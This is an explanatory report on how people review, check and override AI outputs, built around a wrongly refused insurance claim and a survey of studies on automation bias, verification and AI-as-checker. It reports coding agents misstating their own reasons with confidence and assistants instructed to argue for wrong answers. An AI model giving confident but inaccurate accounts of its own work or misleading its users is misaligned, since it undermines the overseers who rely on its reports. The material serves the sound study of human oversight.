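|---|---|---|---|
| Control before the task | Wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete | They felt they had little control and knew little about how the agent reasoned or where their data went | Kept the default settings |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent, split up the task and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code | They could not tell in advance how much detail the agent needed, and found it hard to put their intentions into words | Gave less detail where a standard solution existed |
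| Live monitoring | Looked at logs and stopped agents that had gone off course | An agent's stated reasons could be wrong, and correcting it midway often failed | Skipped it, or watched only for unusually long runs |
| Review afterwards | Read the changed code and ran tests | They did not know the code well, and had to read it again after every fix | Read something else in place of the code |

One developer illustrated the planning problem with a journey from X to Y that stops at T for a break. An agent given that description may write a program that visits X, Y and T, when the developer wanted a new setting for the length of the stop. A good plan makes the output easier to read later because the developer has already decided what it should do.

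Developers talked most about reviewing code after the agent had written it. One read every line, because colleagues made decisions in meetings that relied on his knowing exactly how the code worked. Another found that even changing the font size took a long time in code she had not written. Developers were more relaxed about prototypes, where one was happy to let the agent "run wild". Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts.

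- Developers read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They read the test results and treated a pass as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's summary of its changes, or a diagram that they had asked it to draw.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One shipped a feature in a programming language that he had not known a month before, having reviewed every line and thought that they "looked legit".

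The last of these is a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It also shows that looking at every line can be a weak check. The other shortcuts are more defensible, but each checks something narrower. A plan shows only what the agent was going to do, and a test shows how the program behaves only in the cases somebody thought of. Some developers gained confidence when two agents gave similar answers, but this is weak evidence if both tend to make the same mistakes.

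The study records what developers said they did, so it cannot show how many errors these shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and most of the sample had generous budgets and early access to new tools. The developers also gave agents fairly small tasks, which probably explains why they did so little live monitoring. The division into four kinds partly reflects the interview questions, which asked about work before, during and after a task. The developers used agents from mid-2025, and the particular failures may have changed since then more than the reasons for taking shortcuts.

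One developer suggested taking the second shortcut to its limit. If people made sure the tests captured everything the designer wanted, they would read the tests and never have to look at the code again.

### When a computer has already checked the answer

Mathematics comes closest to that arrangement. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Once Lean has accepted a proof, nobody needs to check its steps for mistakes, but people still have to establish what it proves.

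Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line example of a false statement that Lean accepts as well-formed. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. This makes the formal statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

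Lean would not accept a proof of a false statement, so a successful proof is some evidence that the statement is right. But the statement could still be true and too weak. For example, Fermat's theorem restricted to n = 3 has a valid proof but is a much smaller result. Longer statements are also harder to read. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

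The formal statement may also cover only part of what a paper claims. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader told only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume so.

Even when the formal statement matches the written one, the proofs may differ. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish between an AI system finding a formal proof that Lean accepts and translating a written proof faithfully. Success at the first doesn't show that the written proof is correct. They argue that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. Someone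 who reads the written proof to learn why the result holds may therefore be studying an argument that Lean never checked. They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This applies to the task in general, and a competent reader can still settle the meaning of a particular two-line statement.

#### The Aaronson–Ambainis proof

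In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day and that Lean accepted it.

The conjecture is about polynomials. Take one whose variables are bits (0 or 1) and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. If it has degree d and variance v, then flipping some single bit must change its value, on average, by at least a fixed power of v/d. Quantum computers do not appear in this statement, and come in through a separate argument:

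1. If a quantum computer looks at its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of this kind, with degree at most 2T.
2. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential one that remains, and continue until the polynomial hardly varies.
3. The conjecture guarantees that there is always an influential bit to read until then, so for most inputs this takes a number of looks that grows only as a fixed power of T.

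For yes-or-no questions about random inputs, then, a quantum computer cannot manage with exponentially fewer looks at the input than a classical computer needs. A computer scientist with 137,000 followers on X announced that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, replied that the theorem rules out one type of speed-up, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist. It does not affect the best-known quantum algorithm, which factors large numbers. The proof was valid and the theorem was stated correctly, so the mistake lay entirely in how the computer scientist read the result.

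Aaronson also wrote that he had not yet understood the proof. He believed it because of the Lean certificate and because other experts had gone through it. Four of those experts have written an exposition for people who want to follow the ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says his belief in a Lean-verified result is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied it himself. The Riemann hypothesis was proved the same month in 17.4 million lines of Lean, and studying that proof will probably take years. Aaronson predicted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas.

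Someone who only wants to use a theorem needs to read its statement correctly but can skip the proof. They need to understand the proof when they have to adapt the argument to a new problem or answer questions about it. An insurer often has to answer such questions about its decisions, because a customer whose kitchen has been destroyed will want to know why the policy does not pay.

#### A conference that asks for explanations

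STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission for 2027 to have a video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the conference added this requirement because AI tools let people write papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the field, and such authors could not answer basic questions at the conference.

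STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20- to 30-minute video in which a listed author is visible and presenting. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but the talk must reflect their own understanding, and it may not correct an error in the paper or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits.

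The rule has weaknesses. Authors could rehearse a script that a model wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask a question. Videos also give the committee more to review. The STOC list has 1,665 submissions, about twice the number in each of the two previous years. If each came with a video, the videos would total between 555 and 830 hours. With one member watching each video, that would be roughly six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members. The committee calls the new policies experiments, and authors will not have decisions until February 2027.

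### Interpretation as a loop

Hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, began with scripture and classical texts. Readers could understand a passage only in light of the whole text, and could understand the whole only through its passages. The claims reviewer faced much the same problem when the second page of the report changed how she interpreted the refusal.

Razeghi's *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) applies this tradition to language models. A person asks a question from a particular situation, and the model responds within the limits of its training, its prompt and any documents it is given. The person then judges the response, puts it back into context and may ask a different question. In this account, an output is only a "candidate reading", and understanding belongs to people, who have a history and can answer for an interpretation. Simondon had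 earlier described a comparable role for people as interpreters of machines.

The failure that concerns Razeghi is "interpretive misplacement", in which people treat a fluent output as the settled meaning of something. They do so without knowing which sources and values it assumes, what other readings are defensible, or where the supporting passages are. Razeghi proposes six criteria for judging how well people and models interpret together:

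- whether the parts of a reading fit the whole
- whether it preserves real ambiguity
- whether it presents more than one defensible reading
- whether readers can trace it to evidence
- whether it signals its own limits
- whether users take it up in their own deliberation

For the kitchen claim, the system could have set out two readings of "gradual leak", one covering any escape of water from a pipe that wore out slowly and the other covering only water that escaped slowly. If it had placed the relevant passages beside each reading, the reviewer would have seen the disputed point at once.

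Razeghi's argument is conceptual and includes no new experiments, so it is not yet known whether outputs in this form lead to better decisions. They would certainly take longer to read. Most of the insurer's 10,000 weekly claims probably do not depend on a disputed phrase, and a system told always to produce alternatives might put a weak reading next to a strong one and make them look equal. The insurer would do better to ask for alternatives only where the wording is open to interpretation. The criteria do not depend on the premise that models cannot understand, which some readers will reject. A reviewer needs the sources and the omitted alternatives whether or not the system understood the policy.

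### Letting the model explain

A more practical objection is that models can now provide the explanations. A reviewer who doesn't understand a refusal can ask the system what it means, which passages it is based on and what counts against it. Developers in the interviews already did something similar. One had agents draw diagrams of how data moved through large code changes, and found them very helpful for checking whether the main components were in place and properly connected. STOC lets reviewers use language models to understand the technical parts of a paper, as long as the models support their judgement rather than replace it.

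How far the objection holds depends on what the model is explaining. If it explains why the policy excludes a gradual leak, the reviewer can check the explanation against the policy, so it hardly matters who or what wrote it. The same is true of a good explanation of a theorem. In these cases the objection is largely right, and models should make reading much faster.

When a system explains its own decision, however, the reviewer usually has nothing to compare the explanation with. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that his agent was wrong about its own reasons around 10% of the time, and sounded just as confident when it was wrong. That is one person's impression of a 2025 tool, but it illustrates the problem. For a single claim, the insurer may not need the system's actual reasons, since it can check whether the policy justifies the refusal. It does need them to predict whether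 the system will refuse the next hundred claims for burst pipes.

A system's explanations also tend to stay within the question it was given. The system could accurately cite the corrosion and the exclusion if asked why the kitchen claim was refused. A second model told to read the whole file and list everything in the customer's favour would probably have found the overnight burst. But somebody at the insurer would first have had to notice that the first system's instructions asked only for reasons to refuse.

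## Checking whether an output is right

The reviewer of the kitchen claim has worked out that the refusal depends on whether the water escaped suddenly or over many months, but she still has to find out which it was. She could approve an incorrect refusal or overturn a correct one, and a reviewer who tries harder to avoid one of these mistakes often makes more of the other.

### Five steps

A careful check of a water claim might go as follows.

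1. The reviewer chooses a standard. For a refusal, it could be that the policy does not cover the damage, given everything in the file and anything a phone call would settle. "The letter cites a real exclusion" is a much weaker standard, and the kitchen refusal meets it.
2. She forms her own judgement before she sees the system's. She reads the file, writes down "pay" or "refuse" with a reason, and only then opens the decision. It is too late to do this for the kitchen claim, but not for the next one.
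3. She decides what to examine, starting with whatever would look different if the decision were wrong. The plumber's account of that night would. The wording of the exclusion would not, however often she reads it.
4. She looks for omissions by comparing the file with a list of what a water claim should contain, such as every page of the plumber's report, dated photographs, and the clauses that grant cover as well as those that remove it.
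5. She stops by a rule that the insurer set in advance. She might stop once two independent sources agree on when the leak began, and pass the claim to a senior colleague if she has not got there in 25 minutes.

Checking an output starts with setting a standard, because the same work can pass one standard and fail another. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six AI models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and judged the results by the standard Epoch expects of an employee. No model met it, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A manager who only wanted a rough draft might have accepted some of the same work. A reviewer who picks a standard after reading the output can easily choose one that the output happens to meet.

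#### Judging before looking

The argument for the second step is that a person who has already seen an answer may look for reasons to keep it. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave questions from the US medical licensing exam to 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered each question, read an AI model's analysis, and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. When their first answer was right and the model was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer only 10.3% of the time.

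Participants also tended to keep their wrong answers, switching to the right one only 36.4% of the time when the model was right. The models were right in 65% of trials, so participants would have scored higher by copying the model every time. Nobody in the experiment saw the analysis before answering, so it is unclear how much answering first made participants keep their initial answers, right or wrong.

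Judging first also takes almost as much work as deciding the claim again by hand. The insurer might reserve it for refusals and for a random sample of other claims, where an independent opinion is most useful.

#### Checks that could have found the error

The best evidence on the third step comes from programming. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Several described accepting plausible output without much thought and realising they had done so only when something went wrong. One said an AI system had "snapped me out of it" by citing an article that did not exist.

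The researchers then ran a laboratory experiment in which 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it failed the tests that came with the task, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

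Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a recorded outcome, or 39%. They had nearly always done some checking.

| What participants did about a silent defect | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
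| Fixed the defect | 26 |

They fixed another two in other ways. The largest loss is near the top of the table. In 23 cases, participants made only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what for. In one task, the program kept a running total of a customer's charges but wrongly ignored refunds. Neither running the supplied example again nor trying a sensible-looking test with a cancelled charge would necessarily expose this defect. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should then be zero.

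A check is useful only if a wrong output would give a different result from a right one. Before starting, a reviewer can ask what she would expect to see if the output were wrong. If she would expect to see the same thing either way, she should check something else.

The refund defect was also an omission. Reviewers tend to test what an output mentions, so a list of checks drawn up from other files helps them find what it leaves out. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program treated uppercase and lowercase letters alike, tried it, and found that the program failed.

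The same reasoning applies to deciding whose judgements to examine. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language test of AI safety, used three AI models to judge whether each answer was safe. The researchers sorted the answers by how far the models agreed, and three experts then labelled answers from every level of agreement without seeing one another's labels. It was important to include answers on which all the models agreed, because models can agree on a mistake.

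#### When to stop

A reviewer can always check one more document, and her confidence is a poor guide to whether she has checked enough. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases where they missed a silent defect. Their average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

Time was a better guide. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others, although some of the difference must be the time it took to make the fix. Reviewers can meet a minimum-time rule by leaving a file open, which is harder to do with a rule about evidence, such as requiring two sources for the date of the leak. The evidence rule should set only a minimum, so if the photographs look wrong, the reviewer should keep checking even after completing the list.

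### Catch rate and false correction rate

Signal detection theory, which researchers first developed for problems such as reading radar screens, distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones and her readiness to object.

Suppose that after looking at a claim she has some degree of suspicion about the decision, and she rejects the decision if her suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong decisions arouse more suspicion on average, but some right decisions look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions she rejects, and the false correction rate is the share of right decisions she rejects.

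Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong decisions and for right ones, measured in standard deviations. If suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, then

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false correction rate)

where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share x of the area below it. The insurer's reviewers catch 60% of wrong decisions and wrongly change 1% of right ones, so their d′ is 0.25 − (−2.33), or about 2.6. The table shows what happens each week if they keep the same sensitivity but move the threshold.

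| Suspicion needed to object | Catch rate | False correction rate | At a 4% error rate | At a 0.5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 0.23% | 160 errors caught, 22 right decisions changed | 20 caught, 23 changed |
| Medium (as now) | 60% | 1% | 240 caught, 96 changed | 30 caught, about 100 changed |
| Low | 80% | 4.1% | 320 caught, about 395 changed | 40 caught, about 410 changed |

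A manager who tells reviewers to be more suspicious will probably lower their threshold for changing a decision, which moves them down the table. They will catch more errors, but at the lowest threshold they will also change more right decisions than wrong ones. To catch more errors without changing more right decisions, reviewers need higher sensitivity, which comes from better evidence, such as the second page of the plumber's report or the time to telephone him. The manager cannot tell from the catch rate alone whether the reviewers' threshold or their sensitivity has changed.

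Reviewers also need to know how far to trust their own judgement. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed cancer, before and after practising with an AI system that was 94% accurate. Those who saw the system's cautious probabilities later gave probabilities that matched the facts better, with about a third less error of this kind. But they were not clearly better at telling the cells apart than participants who had seen more confident probabilities or yes-or-no answers. A reviewer with this training would know better when to ask a colleague, but would not necessarily spot more mistakes.

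### Why rare errors are hard to find

At the reviewers' present threshold, 71% of their objections are correct when 4% of decisions are wrong, but only 23% are correct when 0.5% are wrong. The share falls because reviewers see many more right decisions for each wrong one, and so raise more false alarms for each true one, even though they are no worse at telling the two apart.

A reviewer who learns that most of her objections are mistaken will object less, with good reason. If approving a wrong decision is as bad as rejecting a right one, she should aim to make the fewest mistakes overall. She does that by rejecting a decision only when what she has seen is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely for a wrong decision as for a right one, where p is the error rate. That threshold is 24 at a 4% error rate and 199 at 0.5%. With a d′ of 2.6, the share of errors she catches by following this rule falls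 from about 52% to about 22%. At the 0.5% error rate, the reviewers would catch 11 of the 50 errors and change about four right decisions.

A low catch rate on a very accurate system doesn't prove that the reviewers are careless. But if a wrong refusal hurts a family more than a wrong payment hurts the insurer, the insurer should ask reviewers to flag refusals on less evidence, even though this will produce more false alarms.

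This calculation assumes that reviewers stay equally attentive, and they probably don't. At a 0.5% error rate, a reviewer who checks 40 claims a day, or 200 in a working week, sees about one wrong claim a week. Bainbridge's point about people who watch for rare faults suggests that the reviewer's sensitivity would decline, in addition to any change in her threshold.

Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence that attention fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Participants missed most of the silent defects even though a third of the tasks had one.

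The insurer can raise the share of errors in what reviewers see by sorting claims by risk or by mixing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in among real outputs. It can also send every objection to a second reviewer. At a 0.5% error rate, about 23% of the decisions that reach her are wrong. If her judgement were independent of her colleague's and just as good, she would confirm 18 of the 30 correct objections and only one of the 100 mistaken ones. In practice, both would be reading the same misleading file, so she would confirm more of the mistaken ones.

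### When people have seen the machine's answer

Automation bias does not necessarily lower overall accuracy. If a system is usually right, a reviewer who accepts everything it produces will also usually be right, but will catch none of its errors.

Older research concentrated on overall performance. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most of these experiments predate today's leading language models and many used simple classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor predictor of how a particular team would do. The meta-analysis refuted the assumption that adding a person always helps, but it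 is best treated as a historical result because it did not measure people working with current systems.

#### Help that hid the errors

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked separately at the questions the AI got wrong. They assembled 3,957 questions of the kind people face when overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is being deceptive. They chose tasks on which both people and models often fail. 416 people gave 35,613 judgements, and the researchers took the most common answer from three people as the human answer.

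Some judgements came from people working alone and others from people with one of two kinds of help. In one, Anthropic's Sonnet model proposed up to three answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the question into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

| Kind of help | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Accuracy where the model was right |
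|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three proposed answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Question divided into parts (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed when people saw Sonnet's proposals, but the share of all questions where they were right and Sonnet was wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed this drop, though that share is the number that matters if the person is there to catch mistakes.

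A rough signal detection analysis, which counts each departure from the model's answer as an objection, suggests that Gemini's help left people's sensitivity at a little over 0.4 but made them more reluctant to object. With Sonnet's proposals, sensitivity fell from about 0.4 to 0.2. These figures are approximate because some questions had more than two possible answers, so a person could disagree with a wrong model and still be wrong.

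People who chose from Sonnet's list of answers did not know which was its top answer. When that answer was wrong but another on the list was right, they picked the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deceptive models and 16% on questions about values. Gemini was supposed to leave the uncertain parts for people to fill in, but on questions about culture it filled in 96% of them itself, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

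Shi and colleagues call the comparison observational, so it does not establish that the help caused the drop. The help was also sometimes poor. Neither assistant could search the web, while the researchers' comparison models could on two of the eight question sets. On one of those two sets, accuracy with Sonnet's proposals fell by 26.3 points. Some of the lost corrections may therefore reflect bad advice rather than too much deference. But the drop also occurred outside those two sets. People working alone recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for people with help.

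#### Learning whom to trust

Four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice over time that a system is unreliable, as a reviewer might be expected to. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI assistant. The researchers instructed some assistants to argue for the right answer every time and others to argue for the wrong one. They then measured how often participants came to agree with the assistant.

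| | Assistant always right | Assistant always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Participants never learned it | 38% | 48% |

Participants who learned the correct answers adjusted well within a few conversations, while the others did not adjust at all. The researchers take the 48% as evidence only that the assistant's record made no difference when nobody could see it, not that people prefer bad advice. People generally trusted the assistant at first and lost that trust only when they saw it fail. In a separate comparison, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

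The questions were unusually hard. Students in a trial run got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants knew little that could help them judge the assistant's arguments. An experienced claims handler has more knowledge to draw on, but an insurer's system is right 96% of the time, and its mistakes are much harder to notice than those of an assistant that is always wrong.

Feedback seems to help with checking as well as with trust. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, mainly because they better understood what their checks had found, rather than because they checked more often. Practice may account for part of the rise. At most insurers, a reviewer who approves a wrong refusal won't learn of the mistake unless the customer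 appeals. To provide this feedback, the insurer would have to send the results of appeals and second reviews back to the reviewer who approved the decision.

### A second AI system as the checker

If people defer to the machine and lose concentration when mistakes are rare, the insurer could use another machine to check the output. An AI system can read all 10,000 claims in the time a reviewer takes over a few, and it checks the last claim as thoroughly as the first. But the second system may make the same mistakes as the one it checks, a problem Catalini and colleagues raised in their model of verification costs.

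Shi and colleagues measured how closely two sources' errors were related on their questions, using a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the sources always err together. The score was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between people working alone and a model.

Suppose the insurer buys a second system that also gets 4% of claims wrong, and that each decision is simply to pay or refuse. If the two systems' errors were unrelated, the second would disagree with 384 of the first system's 400 errors. With a correlation of 0.60, it would disagree with only about 154, and both systems would be wrong about the other 246. At 0.41, it would disagree with about 227. The correlation for insurance claims might be quite different, since Shi and colleagues chose questions that models find hard. But even a moderate correlation removes much of the benefit.

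The second system would still be useful. At 0.60 it would also disagree with about 154 right decisions, so people would have about 308 disputed claims to read instead of 10,000, and half would be real errors. A person has to read them because a disagreement does not show which side is right. Shi and colleagues tested 260 setups in which a program chose between a person's answer and a model's. A program that always chose correctly would have reached 78% accuracy with Sonnet. On average, the real programs did 0.3 points worse than the better of the two sources alone.

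#### What AI checkers can judge

AI checkers do well when someone can write the standard down. *HandsOnAid* (2026) used four AI models to score an offline first-aid assistant's answers against written instructions, including twelve safety rules. For each rule, the models had to answer yes or no and quote any unsafe phrase. The test included six answers written to break a rule, and all four models caught all six. This evidence is encouraging but limited. A checker that catches only 61% of violations would still catch all six about once in twenty attempts, and deliberate violations may be easier to spot than natural ones.

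AI models do much worse when the only standard is expert judgment. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Across 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% that guessing would give. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap, and Fable 5 already scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions.

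Before they discussed the proposals, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgements they felt strongly about, and it reached the 77% figure only where there was also a clear gap between the scores. The models had no such discussion. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

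One expert working alone may therefore also check this kind of output poorly. Some of the early disagreement came from errors that a colleague could quickly correct, such as a researcher misreading a proposal. In the insurer's disputes over "reasonable care", two reviewers who judge a claim separately and then discuss it might do better than one reviewer with an AI opinion, though nobody has tested this on claims.

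Models may improve faster at judging research whose results people can measure. In the same exchange, a creator of the test expected them to become much better at this, because tests for that kind of judgement are easier to build. It is uncertain how much of the improvement would carry over to proposals that only experts can assess.

An insurer that uses an AI checker should give it the claim file without the first system's decision, for the same reason that a human reviewer should judge the claim before seeing that decision. It should also have people read a random sample of the claims on which both systems agree. Otherwise nobody would find the 246 shared errors until customers complained.

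### Where no person needs to check

Human review adds nothing for some properties of an output, because a program can check them. For every insurance claim, it can confirm at almost no cost that the policy was in force on the day of the damage, that the payment is below the policy's limit, that the sums are correct and that the insurer has not already paid the same invoice. A reviewer who repeated these checks would be slower and would occasionally change a correct figure. Lean similarly checks the steps of a formal proof.

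These checks can replace people because somebody has stated the whole requirement in a form a machine can apply to every case. They do not cover anything that statement leaves out. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, every silent defect passed the tests that came with the task.

People therefore have to check the test, but they can do that once instead of checking each output. Once a programmer adds a test that a charge and an equal refund leave a balance of zero, nobody has to look for that defect again. The insurer could likewise have a program hold back any refusal if the system did not receive every page of the plumber's report. That would have stopped the kitchen refusal before it reached a reviewer. Someone would still have to call the plumber to find out whether the pipe burst overnight.

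## Approving, overriding and answering for the result

Suppose the plumber confirms that the kitchen pipe burst overnight. The reviewer now thinks the insurer owes the customer $6,000, but the refusal stands until somebody changes it. She can change it only if the insurer has given her the power to do so, and her name goes on the decision either way.

### What a reviewer can do

A reviewer who has formed a view can approve the output, change it, refer it to someone more senior or stop the system.

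| Action | Authority | Information | Time | Sign that something is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | To withhold approval | The claim file as well as the decision | Enough to read the file before signing | Reviewers approve almost everything within seconds |
| Change | To issue a different decision | The facts and rules behind the right answer | Enough to redo the faulty part | Overrides need a manager's consent, or reviewers record doubts and approve anyway |
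| Refer upward | To hold the decision in the meantime | Who can settle the point in dispute | A senior colleague with time to answer | Cases come back with no reasons, or reviewers stop referring them |
| Stop the system | To halt it on suspicion, before anyone proves a fault | Patterns across many cases | Seconds for an agent deleting records, perhaps hours for letters | Nobody knows who may stop it |

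Changing an output is harder than rejecting it. David Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), quotes a description of software that laid out a computer chip and left five wires unconnected. The engineer who was supposed to finish the job did not know why the program had placed anything where it did, and had to rethink the whole layout. People are less likely to fix a mistake the more work the fix takes, according to research that the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh cites in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, 2026).

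An insurer that requires a manager's consent for overrides but not for approvals adds to the work of overriding. If getting consent takes 15 minutes, a reviewer with a target of 40 claims a day falls more than one claim behind each time she asks for it. The rule can still be sensible, because a second opinion stops some mistaken overrides. The insurer could keep the rule and adjust her target to allow for the time it takes.

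A reviewer who reads 40 of an insurer's 2,000 daily claims may struggle to tell when to stop the system. She may see only one wrong refusal for a burst pipe even if the system is refusing every such claim, so she needs to know what her colleagues have seen. Stopping the whole system would also delay 2,000 claims a day, so the insurer might let any reviewer suspend decisions on one type of claim but let only a manager stop the whole system.

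### Woods's double bind

Woods was writing about expert systems, programs that offered a diagnosis or other solution for a person to accept or reject. In the typical system he imagined, the program determines what data it needs, the user supplies them, and the program produces an answer. The designer judges the program by whether its answers are usually right, and leaves the user to filter out the bad ones.

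The user is responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to override the machine. Woods doubted that the user had this authority in practice, having taken little part in solving the problem and being able only to accept or reject the result. He called this a responsibility/authority double bind. He expected users either to reject the machine's answers every time, perhaps by finding grounds to call it unreliable, or never to override it, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. He contrasted this arrangement with referring a patient to a specialist, who normally takes over both the authority to decide and the responsibility for the decision.

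A short calculation, which is not in Woods's article, shows how both outcomes can arise. If a mistaken override harms the reviewer personally by *a* and a mistaken approval harms her by *b*, she does best to override only when the chance that the system is wrong exceeds a ÷ (a + b). If her managers blame her five times as heavily for a mistaken override, because after a mistaken approval she can point out that the computer agreed, she should override only when that chance exceeds 83%. If they instead blame her five times as heavily for a mistaken approval, the threshold falls to 17%, even though her skill at judging claims may not have changed.

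Woods's article is mainly an argument about design, though he cites earlier reports of the double bind in decision aids and industrial control. He proposed treating the machine's output as evidence for the person's own decision. For the kitchen claim, the system would present the plumber's report and the relevant clauses, and the reviewer would decide. This would restore her authority, but the insurer would save much less labour than it had hoped. It might not improve decisions either, since people in the experiments on over-reliance followed bad suggestions even when they chose the final answer themselves.

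### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human operator can take the blame for a system's failure, even if the operator had little control over what the system did. Elish compared the operator, who shields the technology and the company behind it, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

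In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, who was alone at the wheel, was employed to take over if the car made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had reduced the crew from two operators to one. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

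Vasquez bore some of the responsibility. The investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. But they also listed Uber's inadequate safety management among the contributing causes, including its failure to guard against operators becoming complacent. Uber had chosen to make one operator's attention the last protection against a fault in its software. It settled with Herzberg's family, but only Vasquez received a criminal sentence.

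### What the law requires

#### The EU's AI Act

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act put duties on both the companies that supply high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them.

Under Article 14, suppliers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
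- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
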